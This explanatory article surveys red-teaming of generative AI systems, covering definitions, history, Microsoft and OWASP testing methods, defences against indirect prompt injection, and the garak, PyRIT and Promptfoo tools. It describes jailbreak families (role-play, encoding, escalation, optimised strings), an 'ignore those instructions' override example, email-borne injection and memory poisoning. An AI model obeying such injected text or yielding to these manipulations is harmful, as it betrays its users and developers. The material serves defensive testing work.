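# Red-teaming generative AI systems: libraries of known manipulations, testers' skill and the relation to penetration testing

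## What red-teaming a generative AI system means

Red-teaming a generative AI system means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find ways it can fail or be abused. A generative AI system is a product built around a model that produces text, images, sound or actions. *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, describes red-teaming as people interacting with a system, trying to make it produce undesired outcomes, and then looking for fixes. Practitioners agree on roughly that much, but they disagree about how much of the product belongs to "the system", what counts as a failure, and whether there has to be an attacker. As a result, a company can truthfully announce that it has red-teamed a product after doing any of several very different things.

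### Models, systems and manipulations

Most published work concerns language models. A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next.

A generative AI product combines a model with the developer's standing instructions, stores of documents, tools for sending email or running code, and ordinary software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team and distinguishes models, usually reached through a cloud connection, from systems, which build a model into assistants and other applications. The same model might help write short stories in one product and summarise patient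 records in another, where a mistake does far more damage. A system can also fail in a part that doesn't involve the model. In one video-processing application, Microsoft's testers found that an outdated component could have let an attacker reach internal resources.

Developers restrain these systems mainly through safety training and filters. Safety training is a further round of training, often using people's ratings of answers, that makes a model more likely to decline certain requests, though forbidden answers remain possible. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work according to which any output with a non-zero probability can be produced by some sufficiently long prompt. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs and block those that break the rules. Tests of the model alone don't include the filters, which is one reason their results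 can differ from tests of the product.

A manipulation is an input crafted to make the system break the rules set for it. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something that its safety training or its maker's policy forbids. For example, a user might get a children's homework helper to use rude words, which its maker has banned, by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate in a school play.

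In a prompt injection, a system follows text as an instruction when it should only process it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a harmless example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A developer sets up an algebra tutor with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. If the tutor complies, the user's text has overridden the developer's, which makes this a direct injection. The example also shows how close the two families are, since the user is extracting something the rules forbid.

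The injection is indirect when the text comes from a third party, in a document, a web page or a message. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email, and one message tells any assistant that reads it to finish with a limerick. If the summary ends in a limerick, the injection has worked, although the user did nothing unusual. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a version in which a scammer sends the message and the summary includes a malicious link.

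Both kinds of injection exploit a weakness that is hard to remove. Carefully built software keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives the developer's orders, the user's question and the text of a web page in the same input, and it often fails to distinguish which of them has authority. A security practitioner, called Gavin in Singh and colleagues, described this as "no control data separation".

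### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Defense Department set up formal red teams to catch oversights like those that preceded the attacks, and the Army began teaching officers to challenge assumptions and argue the contrary case.

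Computer security adopted the practice in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to assess classified systems. A security red team imitates an attacker who wants to get into a network or a building. It may exploit software, deceive staff or try the doors. It has a wider task than a penetration test, which looks for exploitable weaknesses within an agreed scope.

Microsoft established its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool classifiers. In 2022 developers began to use the term for tests of generative models. According to Singh and colleagues, DeepMind used one language model to write test cases for another in February, OpenAI reported on experts' testing of its image generator DALL·E 2 in April, and Anthropic published its work with crowdworkers in August. ChatGPT came out that November. A US executive order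 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The method was still that of a security red team, but the order's examples of what to look for were harmful or discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, limitations and misuse. They did not include unauthorised access, which is a security red team's main concern.

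### A narrow definition and a broad one

On the narrow definition, red-teaming means getting a model to say what it should not. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, a 2023 piece from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called this "prompt hacking" and found it both in that summer's public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON and in the publicity around expert testing of GPT-4. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 practitioners and participants, likewise report that prompting a model interactively is the most common form. One interviewee, identified as Emily, who works on AI safety in industry, defines red-teaming as an often interactive attempt to find model failures, meaning cases that a human would say should not have happened. This definition is usable, and testing under it requires only a chat window, which probably explains some of its popularity.

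The broad definition covers the whole system, its users and its setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues hold a version of it in which the core of the work is imitating real attacks on end-to-end systems. People with a background in security red-teaming also tend to hold it, sometimes vehemently. Will, a cybersecurity practitioner in Singh and colleagues' interviews, said that his job "was not to attack models" but to tell clients that they needed a risk assessment. Another, Ryan, starts by asking who made the model, what it will connect to, and whether someone could swap it for another.

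Red-teaming can be broad in what it tests or in what it counts as a failure. Many security people want to test widely, including staff and procedures, but have a narrow idea of failure. Gavin remarked that his community gets "really salty" when others count fairness and ethics as part of red-teaming. Much of the work on harmful content looks for every sort of harm, from stereotypes to false statements, but tests only through the prompt box. Microsoft's team tries to be broad in both respects, testing models and the products around them for security and harmful content.

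Where people work may also affect how they define red-teaming. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, found that two testers at outsourcing firms saw their role as acting like malicious hackers to expose security flaws. Employees of technology companies spoke more about evaluating how systems and users respond. The groups are too small for this difference to be more than a hint.

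Agreement on what red-teaming means for AI has come slowly. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reported that the concept had become somewhat clearer, but that questions remained about how the work should proceed. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), based on a workshop with academics, officials and companies, still found the term less clearly defined in AI than in cybersecurity. In April 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a technical specification on red-teaming AI as a work item, and its planned contents begin with definitions and terminology.

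### What the Carnegie Mellon survey found

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether the term "red-teaming" referred to any common practice. The survey is now mainly a historical document. Its six case studies are Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the DEF CON contest.

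The six cases had little in common. Some organisations tested once, while others used the first round to decide where to look next. A few had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers were selected experts, crowdsourced workers or language models. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while red-teaming before release reportedly lasted six to seven months in two cases. Time pressure affected the findings because some testers kept returning to the same area of risk, where harmful outputs were easy to produce, and harder areas could go untested.

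Disclosure varied just as much. Examples of the harmful behaviour were published in half of the cases, and in one the full set of 38,961 attacks was released. No case included a complete account of costs. Every exercise turned up problems, but none led to a decision to hold the model back, which is the strongest evidence against the companies' presentation of red-teaming as a safeguard. But Feffer and colleagues also found that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the exercises were not purely for show.

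The second half of the survey sorts 104 research papers by the kind of risk they study and by their method.

| What the 104 papers did | Papers |
|---|---|
| **Risk studied** | |
| Harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech | 69 |
| Harms that people agree on, such as leaks of private data | 19 |
| Both | 14 |
| Neither, because the definitions still needed work | 2 |
| **Method** | |
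| People working by hand | 20 |
| People helped by AI that writes or judges tests | 42 |
| Algorithms that alter a prompt until something breaks | 14 |
| Attacks on one part, such as a training step or a poorly supported language | 28 |

Feffer and colleagues take this spread as evidence that no agreed definition exists. Some of the spread comes from their own search, which covered "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming" and so collected papers from a neighbouring field. They also acknowledge that their case studies rest on public reports, and companies may do more in private than they publish. Neither point weakens the finding on disclosure, which is about what companies chose to make public.

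The survey also covered public comments sent to NIST, the US standards agency, after the executive order, in which companies themselves complained that the term was vague. Google wrote that it was "often used as a catch-all", and many respondents, including OpenAI and Mozilla, wanted NIST to distinguish red-teaming a model from red-teaming a system. Feffer and colleagues accept red-teaming as a loose name for a family of useful tests, but they object to treating it as the answer to every regulatory worry, which they say "verges on security theater".

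### The charge that the practice has shrunk

Whereas Feffer and colleagues found too many practices under one name, Majumdar and colleagues complain that one practice is crowding out the others. They say testers look for flaws in finished models, while the older exercise, in which a team questions a plan before anyone carries it out, has dropped away.

Their remedy is to red-team at two levels. The micro level is the familiar testing of a model for its limits and unexpected behaviour. The macro level covers seven stages of the system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and who might use the product against its purpose. At the data stage, it would ask which groups the training data leaves out. At retirement, it would ask what happens to the stored logs and to users who move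 to a successor that behaves differently. Findings at each level should guide the work at the other. The team would include legal, policy and management staff as well as engineers.

The essay gathers no new data on what red teams do and relies on earlier work to describe the field. The CSET workshop paper supports that description, reporting that most exercises test a single model in isolation. It also points out that testing the model inside an app will not reveal failures that arise when it exchanges data with a search engine or a weather service. Microsoft is a partial exception, since it had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, including complete applications. However, the five cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues present all concern models or applications that already existed, and none shows a red team debating whether to build one.

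The proposal's weakness is its breadth. A red team that reviews the business case, the training data, the monitoring and the deletion of old logs does much of what other departments call risk management or quality assurance. Under so broad a definition, it is hard to say that any company has not red-teamed. Majumdar and colleagues partly answer this objection by treating red-teaming as one component of a larger programme of testing and evaluation, and they concede that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to probabilistic systems. Their historical point still holds, because someone who receives only a finished model cannot question the decisions that produced it.

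### Benchmarks and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because every model faces the same tasks, their scores can be compared. Red-teaming results are less comparable, but red-teaming can find problems nobody has yet written a test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks measure harms that have already been defined, so when models gain a new ability, someone has to work out what harm it could cause before a benchmark can measure it. In their example, the Microsoft team built a trial voice system to explore whether a state-of-the-art model could help persuade people to fall for scams. Findings like this can later become benchmarks, and the two methods complement each other.

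In practice, red-teaming and benchmarking overlap. A manipulation library is a stored collection of known manipulations, which software usually sends to a target and scores. It works much like a benchmark with hostile questions, since its inputs are fixed in advance and the result is a percentage. Some developers rely on red-teaming because they lack good benchmarks for generative models; an AI safety practitioner told Singh and colleagues that it "is our evaluation to some extent". CSET notes that red-teaming is also confused with capability elicitation, which tests what a system can do. Capability elicitation would measure a model's skill at chemistry, for example, while red-teaming would test whether a user can get the model to apply that skill against its maker's rules.

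An audit checks a product or an organisation against criteria set beforehand and ends in a verdict. Feffer and colleagues quote an older information security paper by Wood and Duggan (2000), who insist that red-teaming "is not an audit" and warn that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities, presumably because staff who expect a grade have reason to keep quiet about the weak spots a red team needs to hear about. Red-teaming is also poor at delivering verdicts because, according to CSET, it can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

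### Two hard cases

A company might run a manipulation library against its chatbot every night, with software marking each answer as a pass or a fail and nobody ever opening the results. This technically fits the definition of red-teaming, since the inputs are adversarial and the owner has authorised them, but Will would not accept it. He told Singh and colleagues that much of what people call red-teaming "is just scanning for normal things", which should have happened before release, whereas red teams exist for what nobody has considered. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team built an automation framework called PyRIT and relies on it heavily, also hold that such tools should not remove people from the process. People decide which risks matter, and in fields like medicine only experts can reliably judge the answers.

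However, Feffer and colleagues readily count DeepMind's 2022 work as red-teaming, even though a language model wrote the attacks. Researchers designed that exercise and studied the results. Automation therefore does not disqualify the nightly run, but leaving its results unread does, because testing meant to find failures needs someone to find them. Until someone reads the results, the company still has a useful check, either an automated scan or, if a fail mark automatically blocks a release, a regression test, which routinely checks that an update has not broken anything.

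The other case has no attacker. A user asks an image generator for a boss talking to a secretary, says nothing about gender, and gets a picture that follows a gender stereotype. The user did not write the prompt to break a rule, so it is not a manipulation, and the user is not red-teaming. A tester who imitates that user to look for such failures is. Microsoft's testers sent an image generator prompts of this kind, 50 times each, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues include a benign user in their threat model, the statement of who might cause a failure and how. They consider harmful content that reaches such a user probably worse than the same content in the hands of someone who worked to extract it.

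CSET records a disagreement over whether work like this needs to be called "adversarial". The word still fits if it describes the tester's purpose, which is to make the system fail, whoever the tester is pretending to be. Even with that definition, testing for ordinary use is hard in practice. A practitioner called Paras told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." Testers can collect known tricks and run them again on the next model, but no comparable collection exists of all the innocent things that people might type.

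## How a red-team exercise is carried out

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that summarises its users' email, and wants to know what a stranger could do by sending those users a message. Two published descriptions cover most of what its testers would do. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the scheme Microsoft's red team uses to describe an attack: a system, an actor, the actor's tactics, techniques and procedures, a weakness and an impact. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, divides a whole engagement into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. A team could easily use both, following the manual's phases for the project and recording each attack with Microsoft's scheme.

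### Starting from the damage

Before testing starts, the owner and the testers agree on rules of engagement, the written terms on what testers may touch, how, when, and how they report. For the email assistant, these would probably confine the work to test mailboxes and name someone to call if a real customer's message turned up. The two sides also have to agree on which version to attack. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a separate guide from the same foundation, recommends testing the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and configuration that real users will get. It also recommends sending test inputs through the product's normal entrance rather than straight to the model, so that they pass through the same filters an attacker would face.

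The testers then decide what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, although it comes last in Microsoft's scheme. Testers first name the damage that would matter, then work back to the ways someone could cause it, which makes their findings more likely to concern a real risk. A tester who started from a list of jailbreaks could spend days getting the email assistant to swear at him in his own mailbox, and the company would learn very little that it needed to know.

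Bullwinkel and colleagues anticipate damage by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. Small differences change the test plan. If an email assistant only displays summaries, a scammer needs the user to click on something. If it can also send mail, a hostile message might get it to forward private correspondence without anyone clicking anything, and testers should probably give that possibility top priority.

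A team that plans backwards can only start from damage that somebody has imagined, so it seems sensible to leave some time for undirected exploration, particularly when a product has abilities that its predecessors lacked.

### One scheme, two cases

Microsoft's scheme doesn't assume hostile intent, so it can describe both the email attack and a test with no attacker, such as the Microsoft team's examination of an image generator for gender bias. For the email assistant, Bullwinkel and colleagues specify the scammer, the injection, the weakness and the impact. The other entries in that column follow from their definitions.

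| Element | What it records | Email assistant | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The assistant, with its mailbox access and filters | A text-to-image generator |
| Actor | The person whom testers imitate | A scammer who can send the user email | An ordinary user |
| Tactics | The broad stages of the attack | Getting text in front of the model, then steering the summary | Ordinary access to the model |
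| Techniques | The method at each stage | Indirect prompt injection | Plain requests that leave gender open |
| Procedures | The steps that reproduce the result | The message, the user's request and the settings | 50 pictures for each prompt, with labels added by hand |
| Weakness | What makes the failure possible | The model's difficulty in telling instructions from data | Gender stereotypes in the model |
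| Impact | The damage that follows | A malicious link that could lead to stolen data or malware | Pictures that may reinforce stereotypes |

Where possible, Microsoft's team matches tactics and techniques to entries in two public catalogues of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK and, for attacks on AI, MITRE ATLAS. Shared names make it easier to compare operations.

In the email case, the scammer needs only the user's address, not an account with the company or any knowledge of the model. This makes the attack far more worrying than the same trick played by users on themselves, but its impact still depends on a person clicking the link. Testers who get a harmless link into a summary have demonstrated the attack up to the click, and they have to estimate the rest from what a malicious link could do.

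Separating the technique from the weakness matters most when the engineers repair the product. They could block the scammer's exact wording in an afternoon, but the model would still have trouble telling a message from an order, so another wording might work.

Testers of the image generator have no break-in to demonstrate, so they need many pictures as evidence. One picture of a male boss doesn't establish a bias, because a generator with no preference would produce one half the time. Over 50 pictures, such a generator would show between 18 and 32 male bosses about 97% of the time, so a count of 45 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a count of 30 could easily do so. Detecting a mild lean would take many more pictures and hours of labelling. These calculations also don't determine the right proportion. A tester could compare the pictures with an even split or with the real share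 of men among bosses, and the same set might pass one comparison and fail the other.

### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP published the manual on 20 October 2026, after public comment on a draft. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the contents of each phase when the draft came out in July. The manual arranges the work in the order it is done, whereas OWASP's earlier *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) grouped it by what testers examine: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour while running.

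Planning covers objectives, the mix of skills on the team and the rules of engagement. During reconnaissance, testers gather what they can about the target's design and defences, for example by inferring its model family from how it refuses requests. They then map the attack surface, which is every point where someone can reach or influence the system. For the email assistant, this would include message bodies, attachments and anything else it reads. Testers mark where trusted and untrusted material meet, then compare the map with catalogues of known threats to list what to try.

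In the exploitation phase, testers carry out the attack, and a careless team can easily misread the results. OWASP advises testers to confirm first that a product's controls work under normal conditions, because otherwise they can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. For systems that look up documents, it also advises checking that the hostile text reaches the model before testing whether the model follows it. Similarly, if a spam filter removes the test message before the model summarizes a mailbox, a clean summary is no evidence that the model would have resisted the attack.

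OWASP also wants testers to check the software that authorises actions separately, without going through the model. The email assistant may have only a sentence in its standing instructions to stop it from forwarding mail. OWASP doesn't consider that an enforced control, because an injection may override it.

In the persistence phase, testers check whether a compromise outlasts the conversation in which it began, and whether they can push the system into actions it should not be able to take. An assistant with a memory might store something false from one message and use it in summaries for weeks. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published in September, lists this kind of attack, memory poisoning, among the areas in which its red team deepened its expertise. Microsoft's scheme has no separate element for persistence and would presumably record it as one more tactic.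 This mattered little for chatbots that retained nothing between sessions. Agents, however, carry out tasks with tools and may keep notes, and a separate phase makes testers less likely to overlook persistence.

In impact assessment, OWASP's sixth phase, testers establish what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is on a consistent scale. Microsoft starts with impact, but the two approaches are largely compatible because Microsoft's testers are considering possible damage at the planning stage, before any attack has caused it. The last two phases, reporting and remediation, turn the result into something engineers can use.

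The manual is too new for anyone to know whether teams that follow it find more flaws. It most obviously helps companies hiring testers for the first time, which can now check whether a proposal leaves out any of the phases.

### What a usable finding records

A screenshot of a bad answer is a poor finding because the model's output varies between runs. The engineer who receives it may send the same input, get a good answer and close the case. OWASP therefore wants findings on agents to include the steps for reproducing the failure and how often it occurred. For the email assistant, a usable finding might state that the test link appeared in 14 of 50 summaries. It would also give the message, the user's request, the model version, the settings and the date. Without the model version and settings, the engineer could not tell whether a later improvement came from the repair or from a different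 model under the same product name.

Each finding also needs a severity rating to help decide what to repair first. Microsoft uses a "bug bar", which defines categories and severity levels for common AI security flaws and content problems. For agents, OWASP recommends considering how much the system can do without approval, whether the effects last across sessions, whether they can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo them. It also warns against dismissing a failure just because it is rare when the damage would be great.

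Testers should also record whether anyone noticed the attack. Under OWASP's guidance, a successful injection can still count as a passed test if it set off an alert and the response would come quickly enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. That is reasonable for a message that takes hours to do harm, but an alert would probably not help with a link that a user may click within seconds.

A report that lists only failures can make a narrow exercise look thorough. OWASP asks teams to set minimum coverage at the start and to report, as findings, any categories of threat they did not test. In the email case, a note that the team did not test attachments may be the most useful information in the report.

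### Repair and retest

Since engineers can't yet remove the weakness behind the email attack, they put several defences around it. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic from deterministic defences. A filter that recognises hostile text is probabilistic, since it catches some attacks and misses others. So is "spotlighting", Microsoft's name for techniques that help a model tell trusted from untrusted text. A deterministic defence works whatever the model does, for instance by blocking a known route for getting data out. A rule that strips every link from the email assistant's summaries would stop the scammer even after a successful injection, though users would lose the links they wanted.

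Microsoft says the red team helped identify jailbreaks and indirect injections as key risks for Copilot Cowork, its agent that can send email and manage calendars. Cowork treats outside data with caution and flags suspected injections to the user. It works only within the user's existing permissions and needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes content, unless the original instructions already gave permission. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" in its tests but publishes no rates and doesn't say what it compared Cowork with, so outsiders can't tell how much the defences achieved.

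Microsoft describes testing and repairing its image generator MAI-Image-1 in rounds. The team first attacked the raw model, which produced some harmful pictures, and then turned on filters for prompts and images. Next it ran its own set of adversarial inputs, added detectors for those that got through, and tested the strengthened system on a public benchmark. A final review of child safety showed that the generator sometimes depicted children when the prompt only implied them, as in a request for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. For the next version, MAI-Image-2, people checked more than 2,000 images by hand and found very few that might be harmful, which Microsoft describes as ambiguous.

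Developers can also repair the model itself. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a "break-fix" cycle for Microsoft's Phi-3 language models. They prepared training data, trained the model further, ran benchmarks, red-teamed the result and identified the remaining weaknesses, then repeated the cycle. This significantly reduced harmful content in a range of scenarios, but Haider and colleagues caution that the models still have the fundamental limitations of any modern language model.

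Phi-4 went through a similar process later that year. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's red team spent two weeks imitating both average and hostile users and found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more rounds of safety training. The testers also generated strings of characters that worked against an older model, phi-3-medium, but these did not work on Phi-4. The report still called for further red-teaming across more scenarios and kinds of harm.

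Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that mitigations may introduce new risks, and retraining can change answers unrelated to the original finding. A proper retest therefore has to include the attack that prompted the repair, variations on it, the attacks that failed last time, and plenty of ordinary email. The ordinary email is needed to check that the assistant still does its job, since an assistant that refused to summarise anything would resist every injection.

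Doing all this by hand for every release is slow. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a tool for turning findings into tests that run automatically whenever engineers change the product. RAMPART builds on PyRIT, the red team's automation framework. Each test runs a hostile or ordinary scenario, checks what the agent did, including which tools it used, and returns a pass or a fail. Engineers can run a test many times and set a threshold, and Microsoft gives the example of safe behaviour "in at least 80 percent of runs".

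An 80% threshold would be far too low for the email assistant. If one attempt in five succeeds and the attempts are independent, a scammer who sends ten messages has an 89% chance of at least one success. That threshold might suit a minor lapse that nobody is trying to provoke.

Such a test covers only the scenario that somebody wrote down, although Microsoft claims that an issue turned into one is "permanently covered". If the engineers had only taught a filter to recognise the scammer's phrase, the test would pass every night and the weakness would remain. To catch this, Microsoft recommends in the same post checking that a repair also works against variants of the original attack.

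The most expensive safety failures that Microsoft sees almost always come from design mistakes that nobody questioned early on, such as giving an agent access to a tool without working through what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds such a mistake, the product is largely built and the repair is expensive. Majumdar and colleagues made much the same complaint about red teams that see only finished models. In May 2026 Microsoft responded by releasing Clarity, alongside RAMPART, to take teams through questions about a product's purpose and possible failures before anyone writes code. Clarity does some of the traditional red team's work of challenging a plan, though Microsoft offers no evidence yet on how often teams change their minds as a result.

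### How much testing this amounts to

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested about 100 products in more than 80 operations. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its assistants. About three quarters were therefore more than a bare model.

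Microsoft carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and it reports more than 100 in 2025, an increase of about half. The total of 80 goes back to 2021, so unless the two documents count differently, most of those operations probably took place in 2024. These figures don't show how long the operations lasted or how much testers found.

Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, so even at a hundred operations a year, its central red team can't attack everything. The exact share it covers is unclear because the two figures come from different periods and one operation can cover several products. The team takes the systems with the highest risk and works independently of the teams that build them. Product teams also test their own systems before release, with tools and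 guidance from the red team.

Over the past year, Microsoft also bought in help from ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and from eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

In July 2026 it announced a further arrangement, the External Red Team Alliance. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, argued that many of the highest-risk failures require specialist knowledge, languages or regional understanding that no single internal team can fully replicate, and called outside expertise "essential" in many cases. Through the alliance's academic part, 18 university laboratories on six continents receive gifts. Its operational part is a network of specialists who can join red-team exercises directly.

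The academic part won't necessarily produce any tests of Microsoft's products. The gifts are unrestricted, and Siva Kumar said the company did not want to direct research towards product requirements. This protects the laboratories' independence, but Microsoft can't count on them to examine a particular release. The sums may also be modest. NYU (2026) reported that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and if the other laboratories got about the same, the total would be $450,000. The specialist network could increase testing more directly, but in September Microsoft still described it as under construction.

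## What a library of known manipulations contains and how it is run

A company that ships hundreds of AI features can't assign a skilled attacker to each one for two weeks, but a product engineer can test each one with a manipulation library, which starts with one command and can run overnight. NVIDIA's garak is a good main example because its parts have separate names and jobs. The project's page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, lists more than 190 probes, which are tests that each use a set of inputs aimed at one kind of failure. It gives 0.18.0 as the current version as of early December 2026.

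*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) follows the design of Nmap, a computer security program that sends packets across a network and uses the replies to identify the machines and services on it. garak sends prompts instead and analyses the answers.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose the makers of a children's homework helper want to know whether users can get it to swear. The tester first connects garak to the helper through a "generator", garak's name for anything that returns text when given text. The generator could be the bare model or the finished product with its filters.

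garak then takes a stored input from a probe. On the way to the target, an optional component called a "buff" can change the input, for instance by paraphrasing or translating it. The target answers and garak records the answer. By default it collects five answers to each input, to allow for chance.

The evaluator is the rule, model or person that decides whether a manipulation worked. In garak, evaluators are called detectors. Some look for particular words, while others are small models trained to recognise, for example, toxic text. The rule can be very crude. One probe consists of asking the model whether a prime number is prime, and its detector, judging by its name, flags answers that start with "no". In a log that Derczynski and colleagues published, GPT-3.5 Turbo denied that 7,253 was prime and offered 19 and 383 as factors, which multiply to 7,277. The detector judged that answer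 correctly, but such rules also make mistakes.

At the end, garak prints a row for each probe and detector, with the number of acceptable answers, the total and the failure rate. A single bad answer fails the row, so a row with 839 acceptable answers out of 840 still fails. A full log holds every input and answer, and a separate "hit log" holds only the attempts that worked. The hit log from that GPT-3.5 Turbo run had 11,426 entries. Reading it at ten seconds per entry would take an engineer about 32 hours, so in practice people read a sample or only the summary.

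The summary also needs interpreting. Derczynski and colleagues argue that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode", so a bad-looking answer is a security problem only if it breaks a rule somebody has set. A high score on a profanity probe is a finding for the homework helper, but may mean that an assistant for novelists writing gangster dialogue is working as intended.

### The same parts in PyRIT and Promptfoo

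PyRIT, the framework that Microsoft's red team built for its own operations, has nearly the same parts under other names. Datasets store the inputs, converters change them, a target receives them and a scorer scores the responses. The main difference is that PyRIT also has a part called an attack, which is code that combines the other parts and determines what to send next.

Microsoft designed these parts to be interchangeable. Testers can stack converters, so that one rephrases a request and another turns it into a Word document. A scorer can return a yes or no, or a rating on a scale, and the attack's next message can depend on the result. In a multi-turn attack, this repeats throughout the conversation, and a database records what each side has sent.

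A PyRIT target doesn't have to be a model, which makes the framework well suited to testing for indirect injection. For the email assistant, one target could be a test mailbox, where PyRIT would leave the hostile message. The other would be the assistant, which PyRIT would then send an ordinary request for a summary. The scorer would check the summary for a harmless test link.

garak and PyRIT have become more alike since 2024, when garak could fairly be described as a scanner and PyRIT as a construction kit. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT* page, which gives 1.2.1 as the current version, PyRIT now offers a command-line scanner and a graphical interface alongside the Python framework. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* documentation lists ready-made scenarios, each combining attacks, datasets and scoring, and one family of scenarios is named after garak. garak has adaptive probes as well as fixed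 ones.

Promptfoo, the third widely used open-source tool, is meant for developers who want to test an application every time they change it. Its plugins supply inputs for a type of failure, and its strategies determine how to deliver them. Many plugins are specific to one industry. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026) describe sets for telecommunications and finance, and one that checks for inappropriate medicine recommendations. Users can also change the grading rules and regrade an old scan without running it again, which saves money and helps them tell whether a better score came from a safer product or a more lenient grader.

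| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | NVIDIA | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Latest version found | 0.18.0 | 1.2.1 | 0.125.1 |
| Source of inputs | Probes | Datasets | Plugins |
| Changes to inputs | Buffs | Converters | Strategies |
| Evaluator | Detectors | Scorers | Grading rules |

Promptfoo's version number comes from *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) by the comparison site Agent Security Index, which on 9 November listed the release of 25 October as the latest. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 March that OpenAI had agreed to buy Promptfoo, which now describes itself as part of OpenAI. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI "coworkers".

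OpenAI, a leading developer of models, owns Promptfoo, a tool that people use to test its models and its competitors'. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting a range of providers. The open code is better protection than the promise because anyone can inspect the tests or continue developing a copy, though somebody would have to do that work.

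All three tools leave the tester to choose the target, the tests and the settings. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) calls this a drawback and presents an alternative in which the tester describes an objective in plain language and an AI agent assembles the attack, runs it and writes the report. The paper promotes its authors' own product, but the complaint is reasonable, because someone who doesn't know which converters suit a target can easily spend a day configuring a poor test. An agent could also choose badly, and the tester would need enough skill to notice.

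### The main families of manipulation

Most jailbreaks in these libraries change the form of a request but not its content. In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules. An emotional appeal puts the request in a story meant to make refusal seem unkind. Encoding rewrites the words in a form the model can read but a filter may not recognise. In escalation, the user starts with a harmless subject and moves towards the forbidden one over several turns. Optimised strings are sequences of characters, often meaningless to people, that an algorithm has found to make refusal less likely. Multimodal attacks put the request in a picture or a recording.

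Direct and indirect prompt injections are designed to change whose instructions the system follows. Leakage probes are designed to extract private information, such as the system's standing instructions or passages from its training data. Probes for downstream attacks test whether a model will produce output that does damage when other software processes it. Agent probes test whether a system will misuse its tools.

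Much of garak involves no manipulation. Some probes make harmful requests to see whether the model declines. Others start an offensive sentence for the model to finish, or ask questions that tend to produce confident errors. One checks whether a coding assistant recommends software packages that don't exist, because a criminal could publish malware under an invented name and wait for programmers to install it.

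The number of probes is therefore a poor guide to a library's variety. In garak's launch version, about fifteen probes used the same technique of hiding text in an encoding, with one probe for each encoding. Testing each encoding is still useful, because a model may handle Morse code safely and fail on another.

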